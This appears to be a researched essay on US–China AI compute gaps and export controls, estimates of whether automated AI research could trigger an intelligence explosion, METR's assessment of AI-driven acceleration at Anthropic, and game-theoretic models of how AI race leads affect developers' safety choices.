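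The value of e rests on very little evidence. Parrack offers the 1.9 as a rough figure, and one such figure is not enough to tell whether the same exponent holds for a 9-fold advantage. The exponent may also change over time. When people do the research, extra chips only help them run experiments. Once AI does the research, chips will also run the researchers, so Parrack expects a compute advantage to become more valuable. On the other hand, automated researchers might spend much of their time waiting for the same few large training runs to finish. The exponent does not measure whether faster research would then lead to still faster research.

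The table also shows the effect of Parrack's proposal that a slower United States use twice as much compute on research as China. At an e of 0.5, the United States would do research 1.4 times as fast. In a year it would gain about five months on China, if China learned nothing from American work. At 0.3, it would gain less than three. Its lead would grow slowly, and leaks could easily cancel the gain.

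The 9-to-1 row also does not apply to the United States as a whole, because American compute is divided among several laboratories. Suppose four American companies shared nine units of compute equally and China pooled its one unit. Each company would have 2.25 times China's compute and, at an e of 0.5, would work 1.5 times as fast, not three times. The four could do better if they shared results, but they are rivals and keep much of their work secret, so they repeat each other's experiments. If China's compute were also split four ways, each American company would again have nine times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack's 3.5 is much lower than that, probably in part because so many American chips are used for work unrelated to frontier models.

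Besides faster research, the main benefit of compute is the capacity to serve more customers, which is why RAND argues that export controls affect a whole AI industry more than any single training run. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. Revenue pays for more chips and for staff. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the technology analyst Dan Wang says that many Chinese researchers join American companies, partly for the salaries and partly because they get much more compute to work with.

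### Why the lag is only months

Chinese models are much closer to American ones than you might expect from the chip counts. In November 2026, Freedom Frequency put the American lead at six to nine months, and Ahmed put it at up to nine. Parekh describes the lead as growing from between three and six months to nine.

Such figures leave out the stronger models that American companies have not released, so the true gap may be wider. Anthropic reports that Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models private, so comparisons that use only open models may overstate the gap.

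A company with much less compute than the leader can be only months behind, partly because compute is growing so fast. At OpenAI's growth rate of about fourfold a year, a company with 3.5 times less compute than the leader has as much as the leader had about 11 months earlier. If both companies knew the same methods and differed only in their chips, the follower's models might be about 11 months behind. Parrack's 9-to-1 national advantage would amount to a lead of 19 months at the same rate, or two years if compute only tripled each year.

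But this assumes that both companies know the same methods, and the leader should discover new ones faster. If an American company did research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart and nothing leaked, the Chinese company would fall about 11 months further behind every year. Even at an e of 0.3, it would fall five or six months further behind. After three years, the lag would be nearly three years at the higher rate and well over a year at the lower one. Chinese companies had a larger share of the world's compute in the past, so the gap would have opened more slowly at first. Still, a lag of six to nine months is hard to explain unless followers learn a good deal from the leader.

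Followers learn from a leader through diffusion, the spread of its methods and abilities. Some of this is ordinary and legal. Researchers publish papers and change jobs, and a released model shows that an approach works, so followers can skip the failed experiments that came before it. If followers learn of each advance about eight months after the leader makes it, and have enough chips to use what they learn, they can stay roughly eight months behind however fast the leader goes.

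Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, is a more direct form of diffusion. The answers are examples of good work, so the developer needs less trial and error to produce work like it. But a follower can copy only a model it has access to, so it has to wait for a release, and it cannot learn from the answers alone how the leader built the model. It also still needs chips to train on the answers and to run the resulting model.

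Talent also helps Chinese developers keep up. Anthropic describes their researchers as world-class, and there is no reason to assume that everything they achieve is copied. But Chinese AI executives say that a shortage of chips is holding their companies back. An executive at a large cloud company told an interviewer that getting restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. Executives who want to buy chips have a reason to stress the shortage. The Chinese government also has a reason to deny it, and Anthropic notes that mostly officials and state media call the export controls futile.

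The closeness of Chinese models is therefore weak evidence that compute does not matter, because it is equally consistent with a large compute advantage whose benefits spread to competitors.

### What would settle the matter

Better records could resolve much of the uncertainty about chips. ChinaTalk wants the American government to require cloud companies to identify their customers, as the Biden administration proposed in January 2024. This would allow a better count of the H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad, which ChinaTalk puts at about a million, the least certain number in its estimate. Developers would also have to report how much compute they spend on research, since chips that serve customers don't speed up research.

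Measuring e would take experiments inside AI companies. A company could give similar teams different amounts of compute for the same research problem and compare how long they took to reach a given improvement. It could repeat the test with AI agents instead of human researchers to see whether e rises as research is automated. Frontier developers may already have useful records, because their compute has grown severalfold in a few years while some of their research goals stayed the same.

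The November measures will provide a rougher test. If access to American chips and to the answers of American models kept Chinese developers close, their lag should grow well past nine months as the restrictions take hold. If it doesn't, either their own research is better than the compute figures imply or they are getting around the restrictions. Even if the lag grows, we won't be able to tell how much of the change came from losing chips and how much from losing distillation, because the US government and the companies are trying to cut off both at the same time.

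## Whether automated AI research would explode

A country with nine times its rival's compute might do research about three times as fast. If nothing else changed, it would pull ahead at a steady rate. Its lead would become enormous only if faster research produced better AI systems for doing research, which then sped it up again. Chan and colleagues expect AI to do most AI research within a few years and think an intelligence explosion could follow, but much of their case depends on a single number that nobody has measured well.

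### The condition for an explosion

If AI did all AI research, the research workforce would grow as software improved, but each further improvement would take more work because researchers find the easy ideas first.

Chan and colleagues describe this with an equation that economists use for innovation. Let A be the quality of AI software, such as how much useful work it gets out of a chip, and let L be the size of the research workforce. Then

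growth rate of A = c × L^a × A^(−b),

where c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much a larger workforce speeds up research. If a is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. The exponent b measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

Under full automation, the workforce consists of AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency doubles the number of systems those chips can run, so the workforce L is proportional to software efficiency A. The growth rate in the equation is then proportional to A^(a − b). As software improves, progress speeds up if a is larger than b and slows down if a is smaller. The ratio r = a/b is known as the returns to research effort, and the threshold for an explosion is r = 1.

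Take a = 1 and r = 1.5, so that b is 2/3 and a − b is 1/3. Each time software quality doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or 1.26, and the next doubling takes only 0.79 times as long. Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months as the current doubling time for training efficiency from better software alone. If the first doubling takes that long, the second takes 3.6 months, the third 2.8 months and the tenth only 17 days. Other values of r give very different results:

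| r (with a = 1) | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | Never | – |
| 1 | 1 | Never | – |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 37 months | 1,000,000-fold |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 20 months | 1,000-fold |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 14 months | 130-fold |

Software cannot improve forever, so r must eventually drop below 1. At an r of 1.2, software would have to become a million times better before progress was ten times as fast, and there may not be that much room for improvement. An r slightly above 1 might therefore never produce much of an explosion. Even with an r slightly below 1, though, going from thousands of researchers to millions would cause a temporary burst of progress.

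### Three estimates and little data

The main estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). According to Chan and colleagues, its central estimates for three subfields of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaged over the subfields, a is 1.40 and b is 1.01, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. About 17 months after full automation, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

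The estimates are very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three subfields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only one lies entirely above the threshold. Ho and Whitfill also had no direct count of research labour, so they used the number of different people who had published papers in each subfield, which misses contributors from neighbouring fields.

The average of 1.40 for a is suspicious. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a is at most 1 in the standard theory, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts. If a is 1 and r stays the same, the 17 months become about 23.

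The figure may be high because compute grew quickly in the same years as the workforce, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from extra chips. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains with a lot of compute but fairly small ones with little. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips than the historical record suggests.

Other errors go in the opposite direction. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, such as teaching it to use tools. They also treat better AI as equivalent to more AI, even though one genius may do work that no number of mediocre researchers could. Economists have tested these equations on fields that grew by a few per cent a year, and growth in an explosion would be far outside that range.

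### Whether experiments have to grow

Researchers usually test ideas by training models, which takes chips. A software-driven explosion would multiply the researchers but not the chips. Chan and colleagues cite Whitfill and Wu's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025), which argues that whether this shortage would prevent an explosion depends on how big experiments need to be. The paper concludes from limited data that a software-driven explosion can't happen if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs.

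Suppose a developer has enough chips for 100 experiments a month, each a hundredth the size of its largest training run. Its software then becomes ten times as efficient. If researchers can still learn what they need from experiments of the old size, each takes a tenth of the computing power and the developer can run 1,000. But if an experiment has to stay at a hundredth of the largest run, the developer can still run only 100, because the efficiency gain has made the largest run ten times bigger in effect, and each experiment has to grow with it.

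The need for experiments could decide whether r is above 1. Suppose researchers and experiments matter equally, so research speed depends on the square root of each. Ten times as many researchers running the same number of experiments would then make progress only about three times as fast, and r would be halved. Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9 would become 0.6 to 0.95, too low for an explosion. If the computing power needed for each experiment fell as fast as the number of researchers grew, r would keep its full value.

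Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. But researchers can already predict some results from very small training runs, and a large automated workforce might find better ways to predict them. It might also choose its experiments more carefully, or find improvements that need no experiments.

Whether experiments limit progress also affects who would benefit. If they do, a country with nine times the chips can run nine times as many experiments, and its rival cannot close that gap with better software. If small experiments are enough, better software can partly replace chips. A rival whose software was nine times as efficient could run as many AI researchers on a ninth of the chips. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a ninefold gain takes about 14 months, so a software lead of that length could make up for having fewer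 chips.

Extra chips would still help the leader in a software-only explosion, because it could run more AI researchers on them. But a compute advantage matters most when experiments are the bottleneck, which is also when such an explosion is least likely. It is therefore hard to argue both that chips will determine the winner and that progress will explode without more of them.

### Training runs, stubborn tasks, data and crowding

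If every new generation of AI had to wait for a three-month training run, developers could produce at most four generations a year, however good the researchers were. Developers might avoid the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training. They could also use efficiency gains to reach a given level of ability with a shorter run. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much either method could reduce the delay.

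Ord calls the time it takes to go around the feedback loop once the "generation time". It can be seconds when an AI rewrites the instructions and tools around it, months when it improves a training method, and decades when engineers develop a new kind of chipmaking machine. The fastest loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the rest stays the same. He thinks a plausible explosion would speed up while automation shortened the loop, settle into very fast but steady exponential growth once the loop could get no shorter, and then level off.

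Tasks that AI cannot do could be another bottleneck. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research could go at most ten times as fast. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson and co-authors in which progress explodes despite such tasks if AI takes over both software and hardware research quickly enough. But Chan and colleagues know of no data showing which tasks will be hard to automate.

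A lack of research judgement could limit how much automation speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, asked some of them to design new tests of AI for its researchers. Its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If people still have to decide which questions are worth asking, faster AI researchers may mostly produce more work for them to review.

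A shortage of training data seems less likely to prevent an explosion. New text on the internet is on track to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even today's rate of progress, and people may struggle to write useful examples for AI that is better than they are. In mathematics and programming, developers have got around this by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. Much of AI research suits the same approach, because an agent can change some code, run it and see whether the result improves. Feedback in biology is slower and more expensive, so a lack of data might leave AI much better at improving AI than at developing drugs.

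Chan and colleagues also give the calculation behind their claim that one developer could run millions of researchers. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and AI agents use about 500,000 on a task that takes a person a working day. That would equal the work of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. That many researchers would duplicate a lot of work, and some steps in research cannot begin until others finish. An AI workforce might avoid some of this crowding by working faster instead of growing larger. The exponent a is meant to account for crowding, but nobody knows whether the exponent would stay the same, because no research field has ever grown several thousandfold in a few years.

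### What the companies report

AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, but code is only part of research. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic estimates that the share of its R&D work AI completes on its own, with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI says in more general terms that it uses AI assistance in practically every part of the company, and that agents that run code help to train, evaluate and secure its future models. It also found that GPT-6 failed some research debugging tasks that experienced people could finish in hours or days.

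It is hard to tell how much faster all this makes research. In a July note published by METR (2026), Thomas Kwa interprets an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output. He presents the analysis as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each project needed a fixed amount of code, even instant coding could only double their output. An eightfold rise therefore means that they now use much more code per project. It is unclear from this figure alone whether coding has become so fast (at least 23 times faster, in one version of the calculation) that researchers write code of little value, or whether the speed-up is smaller and the extra code is worth more.

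People's own impressions are not a reliable guide either. In early 2025, METR (2026) ran a trial in which software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but its follow-up produced only weak evidence. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, partly because the sample was small and people are poor at answering such questions.

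### A doubling of speed at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, a broader claim than METR's.

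Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

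Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's internal models make it much harder to explain AI progress as a single jump, when the company released Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. Someone looking only at public models could still see that pattern.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It is less sure about the start of the speed-up in late 2025, when other factors probably contributed. AI progress has sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four capability measures it studied, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new method like this can speed up progress without any feedback loop.

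Outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which is much of what an outsider would need to estimate r. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

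Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a twofold speed-up in overall progress may mean that AI is helping researchers much more than twofold. She works at METR but did not take part in the study. Progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. If software contributed two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for some uncertainty.

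Software progress depends on both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of experiments has not changed, making software progress two to three times as fast requires speeding up researchers' work by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because ideas have been getting harder to find during the months of faster progress. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. But the result depends heavily on METR's estimate. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast and software used to contribute half of it, the same reasoning makes researchers about three times as productive, before any adjustment for harder ideas.

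Cotra says that naively extrapolating this acceleration leads to superintelligence within about a year, and Mowshowitz says it leads to full recursive self-improvement in about the same time. Both results require the acceleration to keep compounding, which METR's estimate does not establish. Research speeds up while AI takes over a growing share of the work, whether r is above or below 1. Going from 1% to 26% automation in five months could speed up research considerably even if r were 0.5. Whether r is above 1 would become clear only when little work remained to automate. Chan and colleagues, citing economists' work from July, think productivity gains had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion but were probably getting close.

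### Whether Anthropic crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra, the company reaches that threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause.

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. The company was less certain in a private version of its risk report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There it said that a speedup of more than twofold seemed plausible, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low,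 but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Early in November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the wording of the policy that Anthropic had already met it. Meeting the threshold would not by itself prove that progress had already doubled, because expected progress counts as well as observed progress.

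### Longer tasks

METR also tracks each model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities AI needs for research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. In METR's original data, time horizons doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America. The November update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Chan and colleagues put the doubling time since 2024 at about three months. They calculate that if this trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to do tasks that take an expert several months.

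This is good evidence that AI can take over longer pieces of research, but it provides little evidence about r. A model that can do month-long tasks adds to the workforce, but we can't infer from this whether the next idea will be harder to find. Ord adds that a time horizon resembles the average time between a machine's failures. It could rise to infinity if a model became perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, even if the model still lacked creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

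### Why a measured r cannot settle the question

When r is 1.5, the growth equation gives doubling times of 4.5 months, 3.6 months, 2.8 months and so on, and even infinitely many doublings would take only 22 months in total. Taken literally, this means software would become infinitely good in less than two years, a point mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects this to happen, and something would stop the process first. But he thinks the equation might still describe a large part of the rise.

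Ord shows that a singularity is harder to reach than the equation suggests. The equation treats improvement as continuous, but each improvement takes some time, called the generation time, to produce the next. If the generation time can never be less than a day, for instance, only finitely many improvements can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. Growth could still be faster than exponential, but it would not reach infinity in a finite time. A singularity requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many improvements to fit into a finite time.

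Ord's most important result for measurement is that data from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless we already know the form of the equation. The outcome depends on the whole future course of the loop, so slow growth can later speed up. Suppose a measure of AI's ability grew 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. This growth is faster than exponential, but the measure would never reach infinity even if the pattern continued forever. Alternatively, r might be below 1 for a year, then rise once researchers found a way to shorten training runs.

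An r above 1 is still evidence for an explosion, but Ord thinks we should also look at how r has been changing and how short the loop could get. He points out that many models, including the one above, mostly describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, in which AI becomes cheaper to run but not necessarily more intelligent.

The difference between a singularity and very fast growth may matter little in practice. If AI made research ten times as fast and research then stayed at that speed, each year would still bring a decade of progress. The second and fourth premises would then hold without the third. A leader could gain years on a rival that had not automated its research, even if r were exactly 1.

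### How to find out

Some of the missing evidence already exists inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring these companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running automated researchers, which would allow better estimates of r. Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for later training on problems with checkable answers. Records of failed ideas could also help show how often methods that work in very small models work in the largest ones. If they nearly always do, a shortage of compute for experiments is unlikely to prevent an explosion.

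Experiments could measure the two exponents separately. A developer could estimate *a* by giving teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 AI agents the same problem and the same chips for experiments, then comparing how quickly they made progress. It could estimate *b* by having one AI model improve both last year's training software and this year's. If a 10% gain took much more work on the newer version, ideas would be rapidly getting harder to find.

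The most direct test would be to give an automated research project a fixed stock of chips, keep people out of the work and time each doubling in efficiency. If each doubling took less time than the last, r would be above 1, at least over the range tested. But the developer would then have started the process it was trying to study, so it would need to have a reliable way of stopping the project in place before the test began.

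## What theory says about leads and safety

If AI research speeds itself up, a lead of a few months could grow into a large gap in ability. Economists and AI researchers have modeled mathematically whether a developer with such a lead would use it to be careful. Their conclusions differ, usually because of one or two assumptions about what the leader wants and how its rivals can respond.

### How a lead pays for safety

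Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which reflects its talent, money and equipment, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, where

score = c + m(1 − s)

and m is the head start a team gains by dropping all its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues set m to 1.

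*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a race in which the winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is the loser's enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

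Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team leads the next by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by going below s − D/m. It would then win, but its AI would work with a probability of at most s − D/m. If it stays behind, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore does not pay as long as

s − D/m ≤ (1 − e)s, or s ≤ D/(em).

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of s = D/(em), or full safety if its lead D is larger than em. Setting m to 1 gives the result in the original paper.

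Aschenbrenner's comparison of a two-month lead with a two-year lead fits this formula well. Suppose full precautions take six months (m = 6). If the rivals are bitter enemies (e = 1), a leader with a two-month lead chooses a safety level of 2/6, which leaves a two-in-three chance of disaster. If enmity is only 0.5, the same lead allows a safety level of 2/3. The follower could overtake by cutting its own safety to just under 1/3, but its expected payoff would then be just under 1/3, and staying behind already gives it 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3. With a two-year lead, the leader takes full precautions in both cases.

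In this model, a bigger lead makes the leader safer, but only up to a point. A six-month lead would be enough even between bitter enemies, and extending it to two years would add no safety. Whether a lead is long enough depends on how much time precautions take, which nobody knows for superintelligence.

Two assumptions make the result so favourable to leads. The first is that a team gains nothing from finishing early except victory, so a leader that cannot lose has no reason to hurry. The second is that only the winner can cause a disaster, so it does not matter how reckless the follower becomes.

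### More rivals and more information

More teams usually make this race more dangerous because they make leads smaller. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum μ, the average gap between the best two of n teams is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five.

Information can make the race more dangerous too. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for three cases, with m equal to 1:

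| Teams | Range of capability (μ) | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first row, two teams that know nothing about their positions both take full precautions, because taking fewer improves their chances too little to justify the risk. Once they know their positions, they take full precautions only if one leads by at least 1, and the average lead is only two-thirds. When the teams are closer than that, a small cut in safety could decide the race. Knowing that they are far apart doesn't make them safer, since they would have taken full precautions anyway.

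The last row shows an exception. When capability matters little and enmity is moderate, a team that knows only its own weakness takes large risks, and seeing its rival's capability would reassure it. Extra teams can also make disaster less likely when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks then, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. With a range of 6 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2% to 0.5%.

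Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version. Bova and colleagues study one way to lower it, a windfall clause, under which developers promise to give away much of any enormous profit from AI. The loser then has less to fear, because part of the winner's profit goes to causes the loser values. Suppose the winner gives away half, and developers value donated money 60% as much as profit. This cuts an enmity of 1 to 0.625, and a leader with two months to spare raises its safety level from 33% to 53%. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from joining when the race is most dangerous. But a company that had won a superintelligence race might be powerful enough to ignore its promise.

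### What cheaper chips do to safety

Armstrong and colleagues take each team's capability as given. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's performance p depends on the compute it spends on performance, and the odds that it avoids causing a disaster depend on the compute it spends on safety:

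p = B × (performance compute)^β

odds of safety = A × (safety compute)^α × p^(−θ)

The exponents α and β measure how much extra compute improves safety and performance, and A and B measure how productive the developer is at each. The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe.

If a developer multiplies both kinds of compute by k, its odds of safety change by a factor of k^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer starts with odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of avoiding disaster. If θ is 2, four times as much compute halves the odds and lowers the chance to 82%. If θ is 0.5, the same increase raises the chance to 93%.

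Jensen and colleagues find that the same threshold applies when developers can also change how they divide their compute. If the developers are identical, cheaper compute lowers safety when θ is greater than α/β and raises it when θ is smaller. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite evidence that chatbots' helpfulness and harmlessness improve at similar rates as models grow, but this is weak evidence about systems that are smarter than the people checking them.

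Subsidising compute for only one developer gives it a lead. Unless θ is low, a small subsidy makes a disaster more likely, because the developer uses some of the extra compute to compete harder. A large enough subsidy pushes the chance of disaster towards zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can spend its cheap compute on safety. A moderate compute lead could therefore be worse than either no lead or an overwhelming one.

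Export controls also widen the gap between developers, but by making compute scarcer for the follower, so the result for subsidies may not apply to them. That result also depends on the prize having a fixed size. If a developer earns more by having better AI, it has a reason to keep improving performance even after its rivals have given up.

Jensen and colleagues also question whether helping the more careful developer makes everyone safer. They compare a developer that knows how hard safety is with one that underestimates it. When only the winner can cause a disaster, subsidising the better-informed developer is reliably the safer choice only if its rival thinks safety is very easy. If their beliefs are closer, subsidising the rival can be safer.

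Something similar happens when one developer considers a disaster worse than its rival does. Subsidising that developer may lead its less worried rival to cut corners to keep up. Subsidising the rival instead gives it less reason to cut corners, and the more worried developer will not sacrifice much safety to compete. In many of the cases Jensen and colleagues tried, it was therefore safer to subsidise the less worried developer. This complicates the case for giving the most chips to the most responsible company. But the researchers assume that every developer mainly wants to win, and they note that a developer that cared only about safety would behave differently.

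The researchers could not solve their equations exactly, so they used a computer to find the outcome for many combinations of numbers. They accepted a claim if it held in every case they tried, so these results are observed patterns rather than proofs.

### A leader that lets its rival catch up

The developers in both of these models choose once and cannot react to each other. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time, between zero and the same maximum. Meanwhile, safety research raises the level of capability that people know how to handle. This safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, a fraction of the companies' maximum speed.

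There is no danger while both companies stay below the threshold. When either company is above it, both face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. The hazard depends on how far the more capable company is above the threshold. A catastrophe permanently ends both companies' profits.

A company's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's rises. If both companies race at full speed instead of pacing along the threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If one company speeds up while its rival's speed stays the same, its profits grow faster by (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh reduce the hazard of racing to a single number and compare it with these two gains.

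If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race, and both prefer that outcome. If it is above (1 − g)α, universal racing can't last, because a leader does better by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between these values, the companies are in a trust dilemma like the one Katzke and Futerman describe. Either racing or pacing can last, but neither company can bring about pacing by slowing down alone.

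When α = 2, β = 1 and safety advances at half the maximum speed, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At nine-tenths of the maximum speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research makes pacing possible at lower levels of danger because a company gives up less by waiting for it. But at any speed below the maximum, racing remains possible at some levels of danger.

When one company is ahead and pacing is possible, the leader may race to some distance above the threshold and then pause until either safety research or the follower catches up. The follower races the whole time. Once the companies are level, both slow down if they are not too far above the threshold. Unlike Aschenbrenner's leader, this one may give up its whole lead. It accepts a tie because many years of safe profits are worth more to it than a short period of larger ones.

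Whether the leader slows down depends on how it expects the follower to behave after catching up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the leader starts with a small lead and its rival always races. The leader never slows down, because waiting for the rival and then racing again earns it about 1.5% less than racing from the start. A leader that is already far beyond what safety research can handle also keeps racing, because waiting would take too long.

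In this model, a lead does not always make the leader more careful. The leader's caution depends more on how far it is above the safety threshold and whether its rival would hold back once they were level. A leader with far more compute might behave differently, but the model doesn't cover that case, because both companies have the same maximum speed and the follower can always catch a leader that stops.

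### Hidden progress and distrust

Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. If each company sees its rival's new models only after a delay L, a company that secretly starts racing can gain (1 − g)L on its rival before the rival notices, where g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the maximum development speed. If models stay internal for six months and safety advances at half the maximum speed, this gain equals three months of full-speed development. Pacing fails at very low levels of danger and survives at high enough levels, whatever the delay. At intermediate levels, it survives only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from letting embedded evaluators reveal their internal progress.

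Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually made a race more dangerous. In their model, a team that learns how close its rival is can use that knowledge only to decide how much to skimp on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies instead learn whether a rival is keeping to the slower pace, and the threat of renewed racing gives each of them a reason to keep to it. An evaluator might therefore do harm by reporting only rankings, but could do good by reporting whether companies were holding back.

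*Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, Fudenberg and Koh, models two companies that cannot resume development once they stop. In the model, the danger comes from developing more advanced AI, not from having it, so it ends when both companies stop. They keep the profits from what they have already built. The companies start level, and one gains a lead by stopping after its rival.

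If each company can immediately see when the other stops, there is a limit to how far competition can push development. But development always goes at least as far as a company with no serious rival would take it, and such a company still accepts some risk because better AI is more profitable. Armstrong and colleagues miss this source of risk because, in their model, the leader has no reason to hurry once it is certain to win.

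When companies learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped, each wants the other to stop first. In one example, profits grow by about half a year's worth for each year that a company develops alone, and racing leads to disaster after a year on average. Each company gets the equivalent of ten years of current profits if both stop at once, but only about 1.2 years' worth if they race until disaster. Racing forever can still be self-sustaining, but only if a company takes more than 15 years on average to learn that the other has stopped.

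Distrust makes stopping much harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a rival might keep racing whatever happens. If trust is low, the companies always race to disaster. If it is moderate, they may either stop at once or race to disaster. If it is high, two reasonable companies are very unlikely to race forever.

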